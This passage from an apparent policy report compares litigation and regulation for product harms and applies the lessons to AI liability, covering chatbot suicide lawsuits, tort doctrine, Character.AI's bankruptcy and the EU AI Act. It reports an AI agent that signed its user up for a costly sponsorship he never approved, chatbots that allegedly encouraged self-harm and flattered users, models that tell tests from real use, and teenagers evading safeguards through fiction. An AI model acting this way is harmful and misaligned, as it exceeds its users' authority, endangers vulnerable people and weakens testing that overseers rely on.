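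Large multinationals may also be easier to regulate than other firms. The book cites a study in which Japanese carmakers had better safety practices than comparable American plants, but their small subcontractors had worse working conditions than small American suppliers. It also cites Kathryn Harrison's finding that pulp and paper mills complied better with some water pollution standards under the legalistic American approach than under Canada's cooperative one.

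Most of the ten cases compare regulation that is easy to challenge in court with regulation that is not. They therefore offer little evidence on whether liability could replace regulation, the question Shavell and Weil discuss. They are some evidence that informal supervision depends on expert officials. Germany's central bank ran a three-year college for its bank regulators, while new American regulators received a few weeks of training on the job. A new AI agency whose staff knew less than the developers would find it hard to copy the German approach.

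### Asbestos

Asbestos, a cheap and fire-resistant mineral, was common in American workplaces until the early 1970s. Its fibres can scar the lungs and cause mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that usually appears decades after exposure. *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*, a RAND Corporation study by Carroll, Hensler and colleagues (2005), added up the American claims and payments through 2002.

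About 730,000 people had filed claims, and at least 8,400 companies and other organisations had become defendants. Businesses and insurers had spent more than $70 billion. Claimants received 42 cents of each dollar, while 31 cents went on defence costs and 27 cents on the claimants' lawyers and related expenses. Legal and related costs therefore came to about $1.38 for each dollar of compensation, which fits Shavell's estimate of a dollar or more. The claimants' share averages roughly $40,000 per person.

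Only a small minority of asbestos claimants had the worst injuries. About 90% of new claims came from people without cancer, and some evidence suggested that most of them could still carry on their daily activities. At least 73 defendants had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004, and the trusts that took over their debts paid only a fraction of what each claim was worth. Someone who inhaled asbestos in 1970 and developed cancer in 2010 might find little money left, an industry-wide example of Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

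Lawsuits also became a weaker deterrent as they spread beyond the asbestos and building-products industries, because it was less clear that the newer defendants had done anything wrong. Carroll and colleagues point out that managers who think liability has little to do with their conduct have no reason to change it. We cannot tell from their figures how many workers the threat of a lawsuit protected, and no one had compared what claimants received with their lost income and medical costs.

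The Netherlands handled the same disease almost without litigation. In the 1970s and 1980s, Dutch workers suffered asbestos-related disease at five to ten times the American rate, according to research that Kagan and Axelrad cite. Yet they filed fewer than ten lawsuits between 1981 and 1991, because a public programme compensated them. Americans had filed about 200,000 claims by 1992. The higher Dutch disease rate does not prove that American lawsuits made work safer, because the Dutch workers had mostly inhaled the fibres before the wave of American litigation began.

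European regulators were slow to act on asbestos. Britain introduced rules on asbestos dust in factories in 1931 but still developed one of the world's highest death rates from mesothelioma. Several countries banned asbestos in the 1980s and 1990s, and a 1999 European directive required member states to end almost all remaining uses by 2005.

The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989. Manufacturers challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court threw out most of it in 1991. The agency did not ban chrysotile, the last type still imported, until 2024. Litigation blocked the earlier ban, but it also reduced asbestos use, because lawsuits by injured workers made the material too expensive for most companies to keep using.

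Asbestos was in some ways an easy case for the courts. Mesothelioma has few other causes, so a diagnosis is strong evidence of exposure, and the mineral did not change during three decades of lawsuits. AI systems rarely cause such a distinctive injury, and the version that caused the harm may no longer exist by the time of the trial.

### Tobacco

Tobacco is the strongest case for litigation, because American regulation stalled. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Congress responded with warning labels and later a ban on broadcast advertising, but it gave no agency clear power over what went into a cigarette. The FDA claimed that power in 1996. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency did not have it, and Congress granted it in 2009.

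Lawsuits also failed at first. Smokers began suing in the 1950s, and for four decades the companies avoided paying damages, partly by persuading jurors that smokers had chosen to take the risk. In 1994, Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers. The companies could hardly use the same defense against a state, which had not chosen to take the risk, and other states soon filed their own cases.

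Discovery in Minnesota's lawsuit against cigarette companies produced tens of millions of pages of company files. The files showed that the industry's scientists and executives had long acknowledged in private that smoking was dangerous and nicotine addictive, while the companies denied it in public. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, had subpoenaed cigarette companies in the 1970s, but most of these files became public only through the lawsuits.

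In 1998, the largest cigarette manufacturers settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years. They also agreed to stop advertising on billboards, stop using cartoon characters and publish their documents online.

The tobacco settlement came 34 years after the Surgeon General's report on smoking. The companies recovered much of the money by raising prices, which discourages smoking but also shifted much of the cost to the smokers who had been harmed. Smoking has also fallen in many countries that had no such lawsuits and relied on taxes and advertising bans, so the American decline is weak evidence that litigation saved lives. There is much stronger evidence that litigation exposed the companies' secrets.

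### A fund instead of lawsuits

In the US, Congress replaced most vaccine injury lawsuits with an administrative programme. In the early 1980s, parents increasingly sued manufacturers over seizures and brain damage that they blamed on the whooping cough vaccine. Several manufacturers left the market, prices rose and officials feared shortages. Congress created the programme in 1986, and it began accepting claims two years later.

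An injured person must file a claim against the government before suing the manufacturer. A judicial officer called a special master decides the claim without a jury, and the claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. An official table lists recognised injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear. If a patient has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus vaccine, for example, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. A tax on vaccines pays for the awards, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

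The programme had paid out more than $5 billion by the mid-2020s. Congress capped awards for pain and suffering at $250,000 but did not cap medical costs. The programme also pays claimants' lawyers, even when they lose, if the claim had a reasonable basis, so patients do not have to give up a third of their award in legal fees.

The vaccine injury compensation programme has been less successful at avoiding delay. The law gave special masters 240 days to decide a claim, but many cases have taken years. If an injury is not on the Vaccine Injury Table, the claimant has to prove that the vaccine caused it, usually through a contest between medical experts. Like California's workers' compensation scheme, the programme became more adversarial than its designers intended.

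Deterrence now depends mainly on regulators, because the tax is the same for careful and careless manufacturers, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the 1986 law bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective. Monitoring can work without the threat of such claims. In 1999, reports of suspected side effects alerted officials that a new rotavirus vaccine was causing bowel obstructions in infants, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine just over a year after approval. Nobody knows whether manufacturers would have made vaccines safer if they had still faced ordinary lawsuits.

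A similar fund for AI would be hard to design because it would need a table of the harms it covers. Doctors had given millions of doses of a few vaccines, so they could estimate which injuries followed and how quickly. No such list exists for the harms a general-purpose model causes.

### Social media

Social media is the closest precedent for AI. In both cases, large technology companies run software that they can change at any time, and experts disagree about how much harm it does.

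In 2023, a coalition of American states sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, alleging that it had designed features that encouraged compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the risks. The trial began in federal court in California on 18 August 2026. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that in the first week jurors heard from the head of Instagram and from current and former employees who had helped design the platforms and study how teenagers used them.

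Meta settled on 26 August, agreeing to pay the states $12.19 billion over ten years. The total rises to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar safety terms and payments, so the headline figures of $17 billion and $18 billion overstate Meta's firm commitment.

The agreement also required changes to the product, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta agreed to set time limits for users under 18, to stop showing them the number of likes, and to ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. When the states announced the deal, it still needed a court's approval.

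New Mexico and Florida stayed out of the settlement. New Mexico had beaten Meta at a separate trial earlier in the year. Florida's attorney general called the sum "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, and the guaranteed payments average about 0.6% of that per year. The states plan to spend the money on programmes such as mental health support for children. The settlement does not compensate individual teenagers, and thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts were continuing, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

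The European Union pursued similar complaints through its Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission began investigating Meta in May 2024 and reached a preliminary finding on addictive design in July 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists the changes the Commission wants.

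| | Settlement with American states | European case on addictive design |
|---|---|---|
| **Started** | Lawsuit filed in 2023 | Investigation opened in May 2024 |
| **Result** | Proposed settlement in August 2026 | Preliminary finding in July 2026 |
| **Money** | $12.19 billion, or up to $17.1 billion if other platforms join | Possible fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue |
| **Time limits** | Two hours a day, with a block from midnight to 6am, for under-18s unless a parent lifts them | Effective breaks in screen time |
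| **Feed** | Option of a non-personalised feed for under-18s | Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, and recommendations less focused on engagement |
| **Supervision** | Independent auditor who can report concerns to the states | Commission enforcement |

The Commission had taken less time than the states, but it had not yet forced Meta to do anything. Meta could still inspect the evidence and reply before a final decision. In an earlier case, the Commission fined the online marketplace AliExpress 13 months after a preliminary finding. At that pace, a decision on Meta's addictive design would come around August 2027.

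The European changes would alter more of the product than the settlement would. The settlement mostly protects users under 18, whereas the Commission is also concerned about vulnerable adults and wants Meta to change how its feeds work. The Commission criticised Meta's existing time limits because teenagers could easily dismiss them. Under the settlement, only parents can lift the limits. But the Commission also doubted controls that require parents to have time and technical skill, and the settlement still relies heavily on parents.

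The Commission's three fines under the Act so far total about $1 billion, a twelfth of what Meta promised the states. It imposed the first, €120 million, on the social media site X in December 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). It fined the online retailer Temu €200 million the following May. In July 2026 it imposed the largest, €550 million, on AliExpress for doing too little to stop sales of unsafe and counterfeit goods (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*).

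The legal maximum is much closer to the settlement. Six percent of Meta's 2025 revenue is about $12 billion, almost exactly the guaranteed part. The gap therefore comes more from how the Commission has used its powers and how far its cases have progressed than from any limit in the law.

European enforcement also shows that requiring companies to assess their own risks achieves little if nobody acts on the assessments. In December 2026, the Commission made another preliminary finding against Meta, this time over scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) points out that Meta's first four annual risk reports had all identified the problem, yet the risk remained largely unchanged.

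One advantage of the Act is that it covers all the largest platforms. In November 2026, the Commission also told TikTok to change its feed, although TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The American settlement binds only Meta, which has an obvious interest in its rivals accepting the same limits and has publicly called on TikTok and YouTube to do so (Meta, 2026). If they did, Meta's own limits would also tighten, and its daily allowance for teenagers would fall from two hours to one.

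The settlement is also an awkward example of an adversarial system. State attorneys general are public officials, and they relied partly on a federal law that restricts the collection of children's data. They used the courts to obtain something that looks like regulation, including detailed rules and an auditor. The tobacco settlement was similar. Both cases suggest that American litigation is most powerful when governments bring it, which makes them weaker evidence of what private victims can achieve.

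### How AI differs

Social media's most disputed features, such as infinite scroll and like counts, have changed slowly. They were familiar long before 2023, so a settlement in 2026 could still address them. But AI developers replace their models within months. A court order about one model's behaviour might be obsolete by the time a judge signed it, unless it also covered the company's testing and monitoring.

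Meta can also change Instagram for every user at once because it runs the service, whereas a developer that has published a model's weights cannot change every copy. Even when a developer keeps control, the harm may depend on a business that deployed the model badly or a criminal who misused it. The lawsuits against AI companies that most resemble the Meta case concern children who used the companies' own chatbots, and may offer little guidance on other kinds of harm.

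Asbestos and tobacco are a skewed sample, because they are famous partly for how long both systems failed, and successful rules attract less attention. In 1983, Washington state required new water heaters to be set at a lower temperature to prevent burns to small children. Five years later, more than 80% of homes met the safe level, up from about 20%, and hospital admissions for such burns had fallen sharply, according to research that Kagan and Axelrad cite. But a water heater is much easier to regulate than a general-purpose AI model, because it has one obvious danger and one setting that reduces it.

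All these products injured people one at a time or over many years, so lawyers and officials could respond slowly to the early injuries and still protect later victims. Responding after the first injuries would not help with an AI accident that did most of its damage at once, which is closer to the problem that nuclear liability laws address.

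## Who pays for AI harm under American litigation?

Congress has not passed a law on who pays when an AI model hurts someone, so American judges mostly apply the tort law they already use for careless drivers and faulty pressure cookers. Courts have been hearing injury claims about chatbots only since 2024, and they took decades to work out who should pay for harm from asbestos and tobacco.

### The first chatbot cases

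Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed the developer's technology. She said the app had drawn her son into an emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot, and the developer had done little to keep children out or to get help for a user who talked about suicide.

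In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, including the claims for negligence and product liability. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether the law would give her a remedy. Conway treated the app as a product where the alleged defects were in its design, such as missing age checks, rather than in the ideas its characters expressed. She kept Google in the case as the alleged supplier of a component, but dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

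The case never reached a jury because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related cases, as Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The companies did not publish the terms. Conway's ruling is therefore the main judicial guidance on injuries from chatbots, but it does not bind other courts.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the maker of ChatGPT that August. They say that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him at length, offered to help him write a suicide note and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also say that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It said that he had been at risk for years, that the chatbot had urged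 him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

Many more suits followed. California lets one judge manage similar cases from different counties, so that the lawyers argue the common questions once. Each family keeps its own claim, unlike in a class action. The suits over ChatGPT have such a proceeding in San Francisco, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, No. 5431. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI with other lawyers before October 2026, and that many of them are now part of the San Francisco proceeding. The group filed four more that month. In a press release about three of them, Tech Justice Law (2026) says the coordinated cases centre on how OpenAI designed and released one model, GPT-4o.

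No American jury appears to have decided an injury claim over a general-purpose chatbot by early December 2026. The San Francisco cases were still open on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) described families waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

Juries have reached verdicts about narrower AI. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33% of the blame for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance software. The jury assigned the other 67% to the driver, who had looked down for a dropped phone. It awarded about $243 million against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages.

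### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her injury, and how much she lost. In a product liability claim, she must prove a defect instead of a breach of duty.

**Duty.** A company generally owes a duty of care to anyone it could foreseeably injure physically, so the pharmacy customer with the bleeding ulcer would have little trouble establishing duty. Duty is harder to establish when nobody is physically hurt, because negligence law compensates purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer. A human salesman who did this would have committed fraud, but the model is not a legal person and its developer was only careless, so the customer may have nobody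 to sue. He calls this the "remedial black-hole problem".

To show breach or defect in a case about ordinary software, a claimant can have an expert look for the faulty line of code. An AI model's answers come from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and experts often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. The claimant's lawyers therefore have to criticise the developer's decisions, such as which tests to run and when to release the model given the results.

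Testing is becoming less informative. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A developer can use this finding to argue that no feasible test would have revealed the problem. The claimant can reply that a careful company would not have relied on tests it knew to be weak.

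To prove a defective design, she usually has to show that the product was less safe than consumers would expect, or that a safer design was feasible and worth its cost. Some safer designs are easy to describe, such as a chatbot that checks its users' ages or ends conversations about suicide. It is harder to specify a design that would have got the ibuprofen question right without making other answers worse. She also needs the court to accept that the model is a product. Conway did, but according to Ramakrishnan no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

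To prove causation, the claimant has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the company's failure, and that the link between them is close enough for the law to recognize. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own act, which breaks that link, although they make exceptions.

Three lawsuits from 2026 show how much the difficulty varies:

- A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). He will have to show that he would otherwise have seen a doctor in time, and that a doctor could have prevented it.
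- A Californian with bipolar disorder says that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). A company cannot escape liability just because its victim was unusually vulnerable, but he will have to separate the harm it added from what his illness would have done anyway.
- Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide after what his lawyers describe as months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law says that he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in just three sessions. The absence of another explanation helps the family, but a jury would have to accept that conversations about the good life can kill.

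Chat logs make all three cases easier to prove than most claims about what somebody read or heard, because they record what both the user and the chatbot wrote. They don't show what the user would have done without the chatbot's replies.

Foreseeability is another problem. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will make to which user. Some scholars answer that courts should ask only whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but thinks it does not settle the harder question of how to divide the blame.

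Juries are used to setting damages for medical bills, lost earnings and grief, but they have less experience with months of delusion. Two of Tech Justice Law's clients, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that ChatGPT made them psychotic and that they are now recovering. Someone who loses $200 to a chatbot's bad tax advice would need a class action, because suing alone would probably cost more than the loss.

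### Speech, platform immunity and misuse

A claimant who proves every element of a claim may still lose to a defence. Character.AI argued in *Garcia* that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words because users have a right to receive them, as they do films and video games. American courts have usually rejected attempts to hold musicians and game makers liable for suicides.

Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was not ready, at that early stage, to hold that a language model's output is speech. She also did not rule that it is unprotected, so another court could still accept the defence. Her distinction between an app's design and the ideas it expresses is hard to apply. Age checks are clearly design, but a tendency to flatter the user is a design choice that shows up only in what the chatbot writes.

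Defamation law already gives speakers considerable protection, and OpenAI has benefited from it. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued the company after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. A Georgia court rejected his claim in 2025, citing the context, OpenAI's disclaimers and the absence of "actual malice" (Jamison and Chelle, 2026, *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*). A warning that answers may be wrong is a better defence when the harm comes from a false statement that a journalist could check than when it comes from a conversation with a suicidal child.

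Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. If a Facebook user writes a defamatory post, the victim generally cannot sue Facebook over it. The protection does not cover material that a company helped create, which is a serious problem for chatbot developers because their models compose the answers. According to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. Character.AI did not raise the defence when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss *Garcia*. A developer would have a better argument if its chatbot had only quoted someone else's web page.

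OpenAI's main defence in *Raine* is that the user misused the product. In most states, misuse that the company could have foreseen reduces the award but doesn't defeat the claim. A developer would struggle to argue that misuse was unforeseeable if it knew that teenagers get round its safeguards by pretending to write a story. It also can't use its terms of use as a defence against a victim who never agreed to them. For example, one suit against OpenAI concerns a woman whose son killed her, allegedly after ChatGPT endorsed his delusion that she was conspiring against him.

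A 2025 California law, AB 316, also bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The company can still dispute whether the system caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

### When states sue

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In an 83-page complaint, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called ChatGPT a dangerous product that had contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide. He wants the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, and the penalties could reach billions of dollars, Stan reports.

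Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They used the same outside counsel, and their complaints share long identical passages, but each state filed separately in its own courts. They mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, saying it told the public, and especially parents, that its products were safe while its own staff were warning of dangers. The states cite encouragement of violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice and the way some models flatter users to keep them talking.

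The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Montana, for example, bases this claim on its privacy law. Iowa has added a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

A deception claim avoids much of the difficulty of the families' cases. Under a typical consumer protection law, a state has to show that a company misled the public, but not that the company caused a particular death. The court can order the company to change its conduct, fine it for each violation and make it refund customers. Florida's consumer protection law allows fines of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so a judge who counted 100,000 violations could impose up to $1 billion.

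Like the states' case against Meta, the new suits are public enforcement through the adversarial system. Bernard and Hendrix suspect that the Meta settlement in August encouraged them. One drawback of this approach is that nine courts will consider similar claims and may disagree. Another is that fines go to the states rather than to the people injured. A company could also comply with a deception law by making more modest claims about safety, without making its product safer.

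### Negligence or strict liability?

Most scholars who have written about AI liability want courts to rely on something other than negligence. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence and compares it with three alternatives. One is vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit at work. Some scholars would apply it to AI by treating a developer as the employer of its model.

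| Legal basis | What the claimant has to show | Main weakness, according to Ramakrishnan |
|---|---|---|
| **Negligence** | The developer failed to take reasonable care | Carelessness can be expensive to prove, and most financial and emotional harm falls outside it |
| **Product liability** | A defective product caused the harm | It misses harm from models that nobody sold |
| **Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities** | The activity caused the harm | It discourages useful models |
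| **Vicarious liability** | The model did something that would be a legal wrong if a person did it | Courts have no clear standard for judging a model's conduct |

His first argument is that negligence covers more situations than product liability. A developer can hurt people with a model it has never sold. The model might cause damage while the company is using it internally, or after thieves steal it or the company gives it away. Product liability generally applies to commercial sales and distribution, so it would miss many of these cases. Negligence covers them all because it depends only on whether the company was careful.

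Product liability may also lead jurors to focus wrongly on the finished product and what its buyers expected, when the real failure may have been lax security at the developer and the victim may have been a bystander.

Second, he argues, as do van der Merwe and colleagues, that developers receive only part of the value their models create. Suppose a model helps thousands of organisations find and fix security holes, but also helps a few criminals break into other organisations. A strictly liable developer would pay for the break-ins but could not charge everyone who benefited from safer software. It might withhold the model even if releasing it would prevent more harm than it caused. A jury in a negligence case can consider those wider benefits.

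Ramakrishnan would change negligence law gradually to fix its two weaknesses. For financial and emotional harm, he wants courts to borrow from criminal law and the law of intentional wrongs. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release a model that does things a person could not lawfully do, such as defrauding a customer.

He proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" to address the difficulty of proving carelessness. Judges already allow a similar inference. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the jury may infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless, even if nobody saw what happened. Under his proposal, a family could put its case to a jury by showing that a chatbot had encouraged a child to kill himself, without needing an expert to identify what the developer did wrong. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable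 care. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken such care.

Courts would have to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests several tests: whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, whether it violates clear public expectations of safety, or whether it contradicts what the developer intended. The pharmacy chatbot's wrong answer about ibuprofen would probably not count as a malfunction under the first test, because an honest mistake by a pharmacist is not a crime. It might well count under the other two.

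Advocates of strict liability include Weil, whose proposals also cover enormous harms, and Renee Henson, who would apply the rules for abnormally dangerous activities to catastrophic harm from AI. In 2016, Matthew Scherer argued for strict liability for any AI that a specialist agency had not certified as safe, which would reward developers for submitting to regulation.

Their best reply is that the malfunction doctrine still leaves some victims without compensation. A developer that did everything experts recommended would win the case, and the injured person would bear the cost of a failure nobody knew how to prevent. This could happen often with AI, because its developers do not fully understand it. Negligence law also does little to discourage a company from a risky project that it carries out carefully, as in Weil's example of the SUV driver.

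They can also answer Ramakrishnan's point about models that nobody sold. That gap is specific to product liability, and a legislature could write a strict liability statute that covers models that are used internally or stolen.

Ramakrishnan's argument about wider benefits is strong for misuse, because the same capability often helps both attackers and defenders. It is much weaker when a chatbot encourages a child to harm himself, because making developers pay for that harm discourages little that anyone values. The two sides also differ little in practice in such cases, since a developer that had to prove its care to a jury that had just read the chat log would be only slightly better off than under strict liability.

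Ramakrishnan does not think negligence liability is enough. He worries that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate their own models, and he considers ex ante regulation urgent.

### Developer, deployer or user?

Several parties often contribute to one injury, and American courts can divide the damages among them. Suppose the pharmacy's customer suffered $300,000 of harm. A jury might assign 50% of the blame to the developer for a model that generates false medical information, 40% to the pharmacy chain for failing to test it on common drugs, and 10% to the customer for ignoring the warning on the packet. In most states she could recover $270,000. If the developer could not pay, some states would make the chain pay the whole $270,000, while others would make it pay only its own share of $120,000.

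Companies that deploy AI cannot simply blame the software. In one federal case that Jamison and Chelle discuss, the employer, iTutorGroup, had to answer for an automated hiring system that had screened out older applicants. The case settled.

Agents make the division harder because they choose many of the steps themselves. Yao examines an incident from early 2026, which The New York Times reported that March. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent struck a deal with a Swiss businessman that committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid almost €4,000 to attend.

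Yao proposes that a court begin with the log of what the user asked and what the agent did. The court would then look for the user's overall goal, a chain of steps connecting that goal to the harmful act, and the permissions the user had given. It would also check whether the agent had asked for confirmation before doing anything irreversible, expensive or legally binding.

The sponsorship was a way to achieve Heyneman's goal of getting into Davos, but he never approved it. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor. A homeowner who hires a roofer chooses the result but not the method, and generally does not have to pay if the roofer carelessly drops a tile on a neighbour. By the same reasoning, Heyneman should not automatically have to pay for a method he did not choose.

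| Party | When it might pay under Yao's approach |
|---|---|
| **Developer or toolmaker** | It let the agent make deals without spending limits or a request for confirmation |
| **Deployer** | It set the agent up without those limits |
| **User** | He knowingly gave the agent general authority to sign contracts or spend money |

Yao treats a companion chatbot like the one in *Garcia* differently. If such a chatbot steers a conversation towards self-harm unprompted, it is no longer pursuing the user's goal, so the user would bear no responsibility and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

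The contractor comparison is a stronger argument for excusing the user than for making the developer pay. A careless roofer pays for the damage himself, but an AI agent has no money, so Yao would make the companies behind it pay. That does not follow from contractor law, though it may be sensible policy, because those companies can add a spending limit more easily than each user can watch an agent overnight.

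Heyneman's loss was also purely financial, so a negligence claim would face the duty problem that Ramakrishnan describes. A contract claim against the company that sold him the agent might be more promising, depending on the terms. The approach also relies on logs that the companies control, though Yao would let a court assume that any logs a company failed to keep would have counted against it.

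### When the defendant goes bankrupt

Dividing responsibility helps victims only if somebody can pay. Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, nine months after agreeing to settle *Garcia*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company listed its high costs first and then "potential litigation related liabilities" in a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Lawsuits therefore contributed to the failure, but the company also said AI entertainment was expensive to develop.

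Bankruptcy automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company. Lenders with security over the company's assets are paid first, followed by the lawyers and bankers who run the bankruptcy, and then some debts that the law favours, such as recent wages. Injured people usually share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. If $20 million remained for claims worth $100 million, a family with a $5 million claim would receive $1 million.

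Character.AI owed more than $50 million when it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It announced the results of an auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had bid over $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney had bid $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the technology and for some of the company's legal claims.

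The two bids come to slightly more than $52 million, but some creditors may not be paid in full. Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Bankruptcy costs come out of the proceeds, and nobody will know what the remaining injury claims are worth until the parties settle them or a court decides them.

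Claimants also cannot count on suing the new owner. The company asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, can run the same chatbots without paying for injuries the chatbots caused before the sale, though it would be responsible for new ones. The rule is meant to leave more money for creditors, because buyers would offer much less for a company if they also took on its old lawsuits.

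This protection has limits. In 2016 a federal appeals court let some owners of General Motors cars with faulty ignition switches sue the company that had bought the carmaker's assets in bankruptcy, because nobody had properly notified them that the sale would affect their claims. A teenager whose parents have not yet connected his injury to a chatbot might make a similar argument.

State officials have more influence over Character.AI's Chapter 11 sale than individual claimants. A group of attorneys general asked the court to require protection for minors and for users' private chats before allowing the company to sell its data (Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*). The company has since said it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. The judge was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

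Injured users' best remaining source of money may be another defendant. Garcia sued Google as well as Character.AI, and one company's bankruptcy does not normally protect a solvent company that is also liable. People injured by a start-up with no such partner would have to rely on its insurance, if it had any that covered AI.

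## How do European and Chinese regulators assign responsibility for AI?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives companies duties before they sell or use an AI system, whereas American courts decide who was responsible after one has hurt someone. Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that lawmakers modelled the Act's core on the rules for toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those rules, a manufacturer shows that its product meets the legal requirements, attaches a "CE" mark and can then sell it throughout the Union. National inspectors (market surveillance authorities) can later order the manufacturer to fix or recall a product.

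The EU AI Act calls the developer a "provider". The term also covers a company that builds a product on someone else's model or sells a system under its own name. According to the annotated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to foreign companies if they sell AI in the Union or if people there use the AI's output. It exempts military systems, pure scientific research and people who use AI in their private lives.

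### Duties before anyone is hurt

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring, reading employees' emotions at work and scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database. Most of the bans apply to selling a system as well as using it.

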